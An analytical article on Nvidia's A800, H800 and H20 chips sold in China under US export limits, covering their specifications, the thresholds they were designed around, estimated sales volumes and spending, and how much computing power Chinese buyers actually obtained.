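# Chinese purchases of A800, H800 and H20 chips as evidence of substitution under export limits

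## What were the A800, H800 and H20, and why did Nvidia make them?

The A800, H800 and H20 are AI chips that Nvidia sold in China between late 2022 and April 2025. United States export rules kept Nvidia's more capable chips out of the Chinese market, so Nvidia modified their designs just enough to meet the limits then in force. ChinaTalk's article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip China has access to, estimates that Chinese companies bought more than 1.7 million of these modified chips.

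Chinese purchases of the A800, H800 and H20 come fairly close to an experiment in substitution, which is what economists call buyers' move from one good to another. The US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weaker ones stayed on the market, and Chinese buyers still had money and a reason to spend it. Anyone who proposes a limit on AI chips, in one country or worldwide, has to guess how strong substitution will be, and these purchases are among the few sources of evidence. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of what each chip could do and which limit Nvidia designed it to meet.

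### What an AI chip does, and three ways to rate it

An AI accelerator is a processor that multiplies large tables of numbers, doing many thousands of calculations in parallel. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for computer graphics. GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU can do many of these calculations at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Companies use these chips for training and inference. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

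Advertisements quote a chip's speed in operations per second. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the numbers involved, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The export rules adjust for this by multiplying speed by bit length.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, limits how fast the chip can answer a single user. To produce the next fragment of a word, a chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Nvidia's H100, which export limits barred from sale to China, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to go through the weights about 48 times a second. Its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 passes a second, so when it answers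 one user at a time it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this waiting by answering many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves many replies, and arithmetic speed then matters more.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and must share partial results before any can continue. Nvidia calls its fast link between GPUs NVLink.

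Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Because speed and memory can vary separately, a limit on speed alone can leave much of what makes a chip useful unrestricted.

### The 2022 limit, the A800 and the H800

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 (its leading AI chip at the time) or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the filing in which Nvidia disclosed this to the US stock market regulator. According to Converge Digest, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that met or exceeded thresholds for both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate, set at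 roughly the A100's level. A chip below either threshold did not need a licence under this requirement.

Nvidia had good reason to look for such a chip. Two days before the government's notice, its sales forecast for the quarter had included about $400 million of potential sales to China that the new requirement might block. China had supplied 26% of its revenue in the 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022).

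In October the same double condition became a published regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) came from the agency of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and its limits on chips took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

- it could exchange data with other chips, memory excluded, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up all its connections in both directions;
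- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The Bureau's example of the speed condition is 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial, so the threshold was in practice a ban. It applied to each chip, and the Bureau set no limit on how many chips below it a Chinese company could buy.

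The A100 exchanged data at 600 GB/s, exactly at the rule's threshold. For the A800, Nvidia cut the link to 400 GB/s and left the rest of the chip unchanged. The server maker Lenovo lists the A800 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. The A800 was therefore above the speed threshold but still legal to export because of its slower link. When Nvidia announced the chip, it said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, according to Caixin's *Nvidia to Sell New Chip in China It Says Meets U.S. Export* (2022). Nvidia's wording addresses a detail of the regulation, which covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden data rate, so a software lock that a customer could undo would not have been enough.

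Nvidia made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. The H100 comes as a plug-in card (PCIe) and as a faster module for dedicated servers (SXM), and the figures here compare the PCIe versions of both chips. Nvidia's H100 datasheet and Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* list identical speeds on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers for the two cards, and the same memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. The NVLink rate fell from 600 GB/s on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. The H800's ordinary server connection adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, still under 600. The H800's speed, in the Bureau's terms, is 12,104, two and a half times the speed threshold.

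Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the original chips, apart from the slower links and, in the H800, reduced performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI models seldom do. A year after introducing its 2022 controls, the Bureau concluded that chips outside them offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

### The 2023 limit and the H20

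The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. In it the Bureau dropped the interconnect condition altogether, so that reducing the link no longer helped. It also put the speed measure on a firmer footing under the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

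MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as separate operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result applies. The calculation excludes speeds that depend on skipping zeros in the data, which are twice as high and often appear in Nvidia's datasheets.

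The new second measure was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. Only the area with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The Bureau added this measure because, under a limit on speed alone, buyers could use a larger number of small chips to equal the forbidden ones.

The Bureau used the two measures to define two tiers of controlled chips. The upper tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Exports of upper-tier data-centre chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The lower tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could ship lower-tier data-centre chips to China if it notified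 the Bureau and the Bureau did not object within 25 days. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, and the H800, with a TPP of 12,104, both fell in the upper tier.

Nvidia responded with the H20. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second and its performance density as 2.9. The speed is for 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, written while the chip was still a rumour, makes the same comparison for 16-bit numbers, with the threshold at 150 trillion operations per second and the H20 at 148 trillion.

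Those 32 points determined which density limit applied to the H20. A chip with a TPP below 2,400 may have a density of up to 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. At 2,400 the limit drops to 1.6, which would have put the same chip in the lower tier. Dividing TPP by density gives a die area of about 816 square millimetres for both the H20 and the H100, which fits TweakTown's description of the H20 as a cut-down H100. On a die that size, the 3.2 limit alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600, so the 2,400 threshold was the tighter constraint. The density limit still mattered, because at the H20's TPP any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have been too dense. Nvidia therefore had to use a nearly full-sized, expensive die for a chip with about a seventh of the H100's TPP.

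SemiAnalysis, a research firm that published the H20's specifications before production began, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

The H20 matched or beat the H100 on interconnect speed, which the Bureau no longer counted, and on memory, which it had never counted. Its NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100 module's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. It has 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and reads it at 4.0 TB/s, 19% faster. At that speed it can make about 57 passes a second through the 70-billion-weight model above, compared with 48 for the H100. SemiAnalysis estimated that one of Nvidia's new China chips, presumably the H20 given these figures, would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with large language models.

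That advantage is limited by the H20's arithmetic units. By the same rough estimate, they could handle about 2,100 passes a second, so they become the bottleneck once the chip is producing about 37 replies at once. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300. The H20's weakness therefore limits an operator who serves many users on each chip, or who trains a model, much more than one who wants quick answers for a few users. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports a benchmark result only 28% below the best H100 configuration, but it comes from a single synthetic test and is weak evidence of how the H20 performs at either kind of work.

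### The specifications side by side

The computing speeds below are for 8-bit numbers and don't include the doubling from skipping zeros. The A100's computing speed and memory figures are taken from the A800, which uses practically the same silicon. The A100's link speed of 600 GB/s comes from a trade report, *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022).

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink interconnect (GB/s) | H100-equivalents |
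|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 1.9–2.0 | 600 | 0.32 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 1.9–2.0 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 (module) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.00 |
| H100 (card) | 1,513 | 12,104 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.76 |
| H800 (card) | 1,513 | 12,104 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.76 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |

The last column rates each chip in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit used in most estimates of China's computing power. A chip's rating is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk takes this method from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on AI hardware, and warns that the method leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software. It also leaves out interconnect bandwidth.

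H100e doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips, which Nvidia reduced in the A800 and H800. The A800 therefore scores the same as the A100, and the H800 the same as the H100. As a result, H100e doesn't capture any harm the 2022 limit did to Chinese buyers. The H20 scores only 0.15, though ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. H100e is a fair first measure of training strength but a poor measure of the H20's value to a company that wanted to run models.

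ChinaTalk counts every H800 as one full H100e. That is probably right for the module version, but the card version comes to 0.76. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the fastest chip exportable under the 2022 limits was 3.54 times slower than Nvidia's B300 of 2025, and the fastest under the later limits was 23.6 times slower. The ratio between those figures is 6.7, the same as the ratio between the H100 module's speed and the H20's, so the fastest H800 evidently matched the H100 module. It is unclear how many of China's H800s were cards. If all of them were, the true H100e total for the H800 would be 24% lower than ChinaTalk's.

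### How quickly Nvidia redesigned

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | US government requires a licence for A100 and H100 exports to China |
| 7 October 2022 | Bureau releases its first rule; the chip limits take effect on 21 October |
| 7 November 2022 | Nvidia announces the A800, already in production |
| 25 October 2023 | Bureau publishes its second rule, which covers the A800 and H800; in force on 17 November |
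| Second quarter of 2024 | H20 due to enter mass production |
| April 2025 | New US licence requirement ends H20 sales |

The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. If Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, production began within five weeks of the August notice and before the Bureau released its October rule. If Nvidia meant its own fiscal quarter, which ends in late October, production began within nine weeks of the notice. Nvidia was probably able to move this quickly because the notice already contained the two-part test that the Bureau later published. TechNode reported that by late September Nvidia was looking at alternatives that it said would "fulfill most of the needs in China".

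It also helped that Nvidia routinely sells partly disabled chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full design behind the H100 has 18,432 processing cores and that the products on sale have 16,896 or 14,592, in part because switching off faulty cores lets Nvidia sell chips it would otherwise scrap. Slowing a link between chips or disabling more of the arithmetic units is a variation on that practice, and far quicker than designing a processor from scratch.

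The H20 took longer. In an article published before the end of 2023, SemiAnalysis expected mass production within a month, but TweakTown later put it in the second quarter of 2024. So for about half a year, Nvidia was barred from selling the H800 and was not yet mass-producing its successor.

Customers could easily find the substitutes. Chinese distributors had the A800 in their catalogues by mid-November 2022, and Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* states that the H100 is not available in China, Hong Kong and Macau and directs customers there to the H800.

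This makes it harder to use the sales as evidence about buyers. Chinese companies could switch to a nearly equal chip only because Nvidia sold one, and Nvidia made each new permitted chip (one that the rules in force let it sell to China) to keep its customers. Without those chips, buyers would have had a much weaker alternative in late 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* reports that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, could no longer sell its MI250 in China and believed that only its older MI100 was unaffected. Nobody observed how many buyers would have settled for an MI100, because within about ten weeks of the August notice they could order an A800.

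## How many of these chips did Chinese buyers get, and for how much?

The best available estimate is that Chinese buyers got about 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s for about $22 billion, and that more than four in five were H20s. Nvidia has never published how many it sold, so analysts estimate its revenue from AI chips in China and divide that by an estimated price per chip. The spending total is more reliable than the chip count because Nvidia discloses a good deal about its revenue, while the prices come mostly from press reports.

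### What Nvidia's accounts show

Nvidia's annual reports divide its revenue by billing location, the address of the customer that Nvidia invoices. Revenue billed to China, including Hong Kong, nearly tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025 but shrank as a share of Nvidia's revenue because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is close to calendar 2024.

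| Fiscal year | Billed to China ($bn) | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Data-centre revenue, worldwide ($bn) | Of which compute ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.8 | 21% | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 17% | 47.5 | 38.9 |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 13% | 115.3 | 102.3 |

The China column covers everything Nvidia sells there, so it counts a distributor's order for gaming cards as well as an order for H20s. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 describes four markets: data centres, gaming, professional visualisation (mostly graphics chips for workstations) and cars. Gaming brought in 34% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in fiscal 2023 and 17% in fiscal 2024, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, but its share in China may have been different. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, which relays a Reuters report, describes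 gaming shipments to China rising while the H20 struggled to compete with a Huawei chip.

Sorting sales by billing address can also understate or overstate Chinese purchases. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. If a Chinese internet company buys its servers from a maker that Nvidia invoices in Taiwan, those chips are missing from the China column. If a Chinese server maker sells its machines abroad, the column includes chips that left the country. Sorting customers by headquarters location would give a third total.

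Nvidia's remarks about its data-centre business, which the research institute Epoch AI collects in the notes to its sales model, are more useful. Epoch AI puts China's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at 19% in the period when the A800 and H800 were on sale. Nvidia said its data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter to 28 January 2024, after the second export rule.

These remarks allow a rough division of the fiscal 2024 figure. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in the nine months to 29 October 2023 was $29.1 billion, and 19% of that is $5.5 billion. Somewhat more than half of the $10.3 billion billed to China that year was therefore for data centres, and most of the rest was for gaming cards and other products. The $5.5 billion includes the cables and switches that connect chips, so sales of the chips themselves were lower.

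### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's model uses the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter to estimate how many chips the company sold. It covers every Nvidia AI chip sold since 2022, and those sold to China are a small part of the total.

1. Epoch takes Nvidia's compute revenue, the part of data-centre revenue that excludes networking equipment. It removes between 1% and 5% for software and cloud services.
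2. It assigns a share of what remains to each type of chip, using what Nvidia's managers said on earnings calls. The A800 and H800 together get about 20% through late 2023. The H20 gets about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025.
3. It divides each chip's revenue by an average price.
4. It gives the uncertain inputs ranges instead of single values and reports the median result with a 90% range.

Step 2 relies on a large assumption for the A800 and H800. Nvidia never reported revenue for either chip separately, so Epoch AI infers their volumes by, in effect, treating China's spending on Nvidia compute as spending on these two chips. Any other data-centre products that Chinese customers bought therefore raise the count. For example, Epoch sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre card released in 2023, to zero for lack of information, although one analyst had forecast worldwide L40 sales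 of $2 billion to $3 billion for that year.

The H20's 13% has a different weakness. In its notes, Epoch justifies the figure partly by China's share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, which is the same 13% as in the table above and covers all revenue, including gaming. If Chinese customers bought a larger share of Nvidia's gaming cards than of its AI chips, 13% is too high for the H20. Nvidia's revenue outside data centres was about $15 billion in fiscal 2025. If China accounted for a quarter of that, its share of data-centre revenue would be between 11% and 12%, and the H20 count for 2024 would fall by roughly an eighth.

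Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, which Epoch calculates as about 13% of compute revenue. This supports the higher figure, but the quarter may not be typical because it was the chip's last on open sale in China.

Prices are the most uncertain input. The table lists the main reports Epoch uses and the range it chose. The midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high prices (the square root of their product).

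| Chip | Reported prices | Range in the model | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | About $10,000 (*Financial Times*, 2023) | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H800 | About $280,000 for a server with eight chips (Reuters) | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $12,000–15,000 (Reuters, February 2024); $12,000 (TechPowerUp, July 2024) | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |

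The reported price of $280,000 for an eight-chip H800 server works out at $35,000 per chip, but it also covers processors, memory, a chassis and power supplies. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100s in a comparable $270,000 server accounted for $195,000, or about $24,000 each. Epoch's range runs from $25,000, slightly above SemiAnalysis's figure, to $35,000. Epoch also found an article quoting "street" prices for the H800 of up to $69,000, but dismisses the upper end as unrepresentative.

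Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the prices journalists hear in China can also undercount the chips. Those prices are what final buyers pay, but Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, and it receives less per chip if distributors keep a margin. A margin of 10% of the final price would make the true count about 11% higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines its chip prices as those paid by the final customer. Complete servers that Nvidia sells itself have the opposite effect, because their price includes parts other than the chips. Epoch widened its price ranges to allow for these extra parts.

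### One quarter worked by hand

The quarter to 29 October 2023 was the last before Nvidia had to stop selling the A800 and H800, and simple arithmetic on Nvidia's published numbers is enough to work through it.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $14.51 billion. Compute made up 82% of data-centre revenue over the whole fiscal year ($38.9 billion of $47.5 billion), and applying that share gives compute revenue of $11.9 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud services leaves $11.5 billion of hardware. China's 19% share of that is $2.2 billion.

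The number of chips that $2.2 billion bought depends on the mix of H800s and A800s. That sum would pay for about 74,000 H800s at $29,600 each or about 180,000 A800s at $12,200 each. Nvidia never disclosed the mix, so no filing narrows the range further. Each $100 million shifted from H800s to A800s means about 3,400 fewer H800s and about 8,200 more A800s.

Epoch AI's published data, listed by calendar quarter, show the mix of A800s and H800s it chose. The last quarter of 2023 has 9,071 A800s and 19,971 H800s and the next quarter has none, so these must be the sales from 1 to 29 October alone. Epoch assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, so scaling up from 29 days to 91 gives about 28,500 A800s and 62,700 H800s for the whole fiscal quarter. At the midpoint prices, the A800s cost $0.35 billion and the H800s $1.85 billion, again $2.2 billion in total.

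The match confirms that the hand calculation follows the same steps as Epoch's model, but not that the model is right, since both start from the same revenue and the same share. Epoch's ranges, scaled up in the same way, are 22,000 to 37,000 A800s and 50,000 to 78,000 H800s.

### The quarterly estimates

The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates for each calendar quarter, in thousands of chips, generated on 28 January 2026. The 5th and 95th percentiles are in brackets. The last column is the median number of chips multiplied by Epoch's reference prices of $12,000 for the A800 and H20 and $30,000 for the H800.

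| Quarter | A800 | H800 | H20 | Spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 28.1 (21.5–36.5) | | | 0.34 |
| Q1 2023 | 29.3 (22.4–38.1) | 7.4 (6.0–9.3) | | 0.57 |
| Q2 2023 | 26.2 (20.1–34.3) | 32.3 (26.0–39.8) | | 1.28 |
| Q3 2023 | 28.4 (21.9–37.1) | 56.8 (45.7–70.3) | | 2.04 |
| Q4 2023 | 9.1 (7.0–11.8) | 20.0 (16.1–24.8) | | 0.71 |
| Q1 2024 | | | 139.1 (107.1–181.8) | 1.67 |
| Q2 2024 | | | 223.8 (172.9–290.5) | 2.69 |
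| Q3 2024 | | | 274.5 (212.3–354.3) | 3.29 |
| Q4 2024 | | | 325.4 (251.1–424.4) | 3.90 |
| Q1 2025 | | | 362.4 (298.2–439.7) | 4.35 |
| Q2 2025 | | | 153.1 (128.9–180.7) | 1.84 |
| Q3 2025 | | | 17.2 (14.5–20.3) | 0.21 |
| Total | 121.1 | 116.4 | 1,495.4 | 22.89 |

By the end of 2024 the H20 total had reached 963,000. Adding up the low and high ends of Epoch's estimates for the four 2024 quarters gives a range of 743,000 to 1.25 million. This method assumes that Epoch's errors all run in the same direction, which is probably mostly true because a price that is wrong for one quarter is likely to be wrong in the same way for the next. The same method gives a range of 1.4 million to 2.2 million for all three chips.

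The H20 ranges are wider for 2024 than for 2025. The high end is about 1.7 times the low end in 2024 and about 1.4 times in the second quarter of 2025. For 2025, Epoch had a narrower price range and an H20 revenue figure from Nvidia. In 2024, the price range alone accounts for a factor of 1.5.

The spending estimate depends less on the assumed price than the chip count does. If the H20 sold for $10,000 in 2024, Chinese buyers got about 22% more chips than the midpoint price implies, but paid the same total. This is slightly harder to see in the table because Epoch calculates spending by multiplying units by a round reference price, and publishes no range for the result. Calculating H20 spending directly from revenue gives nearly the same total. 13% of fiscal 2025's compute revenue, less 3% for software and cloud services, is $12.9 billion. Adding the $4.6 billion from early 2025 makes $17.5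 billion, against $17.9 billion in the table.

Several rows need correcting or careful handling.

**The last H20 sales did not go to China.** Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter to late July 2025, and about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer elsewhere, according to results quoted in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (Bishop 2025). At $11,400 each, that is about 57,000 chips, which make up the whole of the third-quarter row and part of the second-quarter one. Epoch AI knows of the sale, which it puts at about $500 million, but counts all H20s as sold to China because it considers the effect negligible. The sale is about 4% of the H20 total. Removing it leaves about 1.44 million H20s and lowers spending on all three chips to about $22 billion.

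The first H20 row is probably too high. Epoch dates the first H20 shipments to February 2024 and estimates that 139,000 were sold by the end of March, but TweakTown had reported that mass production would begin in the second quarter. If TweakTown was right, Epoch's model must have counted some Chinese spending on other products as H20 purchases.

**The quarterly growth in Epoch's H20 estimates mostly reflects Nvidia's worldwide sales.** Epoch lists one share, about 13%, for the H20's entire time on the market, and its quarterly numbers are close to what a constant share of Nvidia's growing compute revenue would produce. The rise from 224,000 chips in the second quarter of 2024 to 325,000 in the fourth is therefore weak evidence that Chinese demand grew at that pace. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* reports analyst Claus Aasholm's claim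 that growth was much faster, at 50% every quarter. Starting from Epoch's second-quarter figure, that rate would have meant about 500,000 H20s in the fourth quarter. It may fit the launch period, when sales were starting from almost nothing, but 50% growth every quarter for the whole year would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's China revenue.

**The counts depend on the version of the data.** Epoch AI released the database on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Three weeks later it reported that a bug had set Nvidia's chip prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended, which made the unit counts too low. The figures above include the correction, so an H20 count copied from the first release is likely to be lower, even though it describes the same sales.

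None of the rows includes chips that smugglers brought into China, which Epoch estimates separately.

### Which figures are independent of one another?

Several published numbers agree with Epoch's, and the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

ChinaTalk reports 121,077 A800s, 116,423 H800s and 1,495,352 H20s. It took these figures from Epoch, so they match the column totals in the table above and are not an independent estimate. The H20 figure therefore covers the whole period to the third quarter of 2025, including the chips that went to a customer outside China.

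In 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would ship over one million H20s to China that year and earn over $12 billion from them, which implies a price of about $12,000 per chip. TechNode reported the forecast, citing a Chinese trade site. Epoch's figure for calendar 2024 is 963,000 chips, worth $11.6 billion at its reference price.

This agreement is weaker evidence if both sides got their prices from the same source. Epoch's sources for the H20 price include a February 2025 Reuters report in which unnamed analysts estimated 2024 sales of about one million H20s for over $12 billion. Those are almost exactly SemiAnalysis's numbers from the year before, so the analysts may well have been SemiAnalysis or people repeating its forecast. Epoch's price is therefore partly based on an estimate that already included a count of one million. But Epoch also had two separate reports of prices at $12,000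 or a little more, so it would probably have chosen a similar range without the analysts' estimate.

The agreement on revenue is better evidence. SemiAnalysis made its forecast during the year, and it came within a few per cent of the figure Epoch derived from what Nvidia reported afterwards. SemiAnalysis may also have started from Nvidia's earlier statements about China, so the two figures are not fully independent, but its forecast could still have been wrong.

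Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also cites roughly one million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China in 2024. It says that most Nvidia chips of this kind were H800s and H20s, although Nvidia had stopped selling the H800 there by the end of 2023. The one million figure probably comes from the same analysts' estimate, so it is not additional evidence.

The market research firm IDC has a much higher count, which seems to come from a different source than Epoch's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, citing Reuters, reports IDC's figures of 2.2 million Nvidia cards and 55% of the Chinese market. The highest total for any four consecutive quarters in Epoch's table is 1.19 million, little more than half as many. IDC's total probably includes cards that Epoch leaves out, such as cheaper data-centre models. The report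 does not break the total down by chip, so it can't be used to correct the H20 figure.

Epoch has one strong check on its overall Nvidia model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. But Huang's figures exclude China, so they test the method on the chips for which Epoch has the best price data and not on the A800, H800 or H20. Nvidia has not given a comparable total for any of those three.

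### How much each kind of source can support

Nvidia's filings are the strongest evidence of how much Chinese buyers spent, because the company is accountable for them to regulators and shareholders. They show beyond serious doubt that Chinese customers kept buying from Nvidia on a large and growing scale after October 2022. The filings' figures for revenue by billing location also help test estimates of chip sales. The model implies that H20s accounted for about three quarters of the $17.1 billion billed to China in fiscal 2025, which is plausible. An estimate of two million H20s in that year, at $12,000 each, implies $24 billion in sales and could be right only if Nvidia had billed a large part of them elsewhere. The filings do not separate H20 sales from gaming card sales, or A800 sales from H800 sales.

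Epoch's Nvidia model is the best source for the number of chips, with a margin of error of about a third in either direction. It is accurate enough to establish that Chinese buyers got roughly a million H20s in 2024, and that they got several times as many H20s as A800s and H800s combined. It is too imprecise to date a change in demand to a particular quarter. Its split between the A800 and the H800 is even less reliable, because Epoch had only general comments on earnings calls to base it on. Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong when there is little direct evidence. Epoch first put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, largely by inference from data-centre sites, then cut it to 1.4 million after Amazon published a total. The Nvidia model is based on reported revenue, so its H20 figure is unlikely to be wrong by that much.

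Press reports with unnamed sources are useful mainly for prices. Several reporters, asking at different times, put the H20 at between $12,000 and $15,000, and such reports can't support a much narrower range. The reports also recorded that Nvidia cut the price when supply was plentiful, which filings would not show. They are much less reliable for totals, because a source at a distributor knows what one customer paid but seldom what the whole country bought. Reports of large advance orders can also overstate purchases, because a buyer can cancel or Nvidia can fail to deliver. Nvidia books revenue on delivery, so orders that fell through do not appear in its accounts or in Epoch's estimates.

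## Did the permitted chips replace the lost computing power, or only the spending?

The permitted chips replaced the spending, but they replaced the computing power only until the US tightened its export limits in late 2023. The A800 and H800 gave Chinese buyers about as much peak computing power per dollar as the chips they stood in for, while the H20 gave them about a third as much per dollar as an H100 would have. But a dollar spent on H20s bought more than twice as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on H100s, so whether the H20 made up for the loss depends on whether the buyer needed computing power or memory bandwidth.

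### Counting peak arithmetic

The table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 chip counts, multiplied by each chip's H100e rating, and Epoch's reference prices. The H100 row is for comparison.

| Chip | Number sold | Price per chip | Spending ($bn) | H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,100 | $12,000 | 1.45 | 38,200 | $38,100 |
| H800 | 116,400 | $30,000 | 3.49 | 116,400 | $30,000 |
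| A800 and H800 together | 237,500 | | 4.95 | 154,600 | $32,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,400 | $12,000 | 17.94 | 223,700 | $80,200 |
| H100 | | $25,000 | | | $25,000 |

Chinese buyers spent 3.6 times as much on H20s as on the two earlier chips but got 1.4 times as much peak computing power. The H20 row includes about 57,000 chips that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China. Without them, the total is about 215,000 H100e for $17.3 billion, and the price per H100e is the same.

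Price per H100e is a better guide than the speed of a single chip, because a buyer can make up for a weak chip by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, uses the same reasoning in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), its analysis of a later export proposal, arguing that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip where buyers can link different chips in similar ways. The $17.9 billion spent on H20s would have paid for about 718,000 H100s at $25,000 each, so buyers got only 31% of the arithmetic performance that the same money bought elsewhere. This comparison holds spending fixed, so it does not show how much Chinese companies would have spent if they could have bought H100s.

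Two quarters make the change easier to see. In the third quarter of 2023, the last full quarter of A800 and H800 sales, Chinese buyers got:

- 28,400 A800s, worth 9,000 H100e, for $0.34 billion;
- 56,800 H800s, worth 56,800 H100e, for $1.70 billion.

Together, those purchases came to about 65,700 H100 equivalents (H100e) for $2.0 billion. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Chinese buyers bought 325,400 H20s, worth 48,700 H100e, for $3.9 billion. They spent 91% more and got 26% less computing power. Even in the first quarter of 2025, the H20's best, they got only 54,200 H100e for $4.35 billion.

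The estimates are least reliable for single quarters, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Over the roughly thirteen months when the A800 and H800 were on sale, buyers got 155,000 H100e for $4.9 billion. In 2024, when the H20 was on sale for about eleven months, they got 144,000 H100e for $11.6 billion.

Meanwhile the rest of the world was buying much faster chips. Nvidia's sales of A100s, H100s and their successors rose from about 277,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2023 to 1.19 million in the fourth quarter of 2024. The permitted chips' share of the computing power Nvidia sold fell from 19% to 4%, while their share of spending on Nvidia's AI chips fell only from 22% to 14%. Judging the 2023 limit by Nvidia's Chinese revenue would therefore miss most of its effect on computing power.

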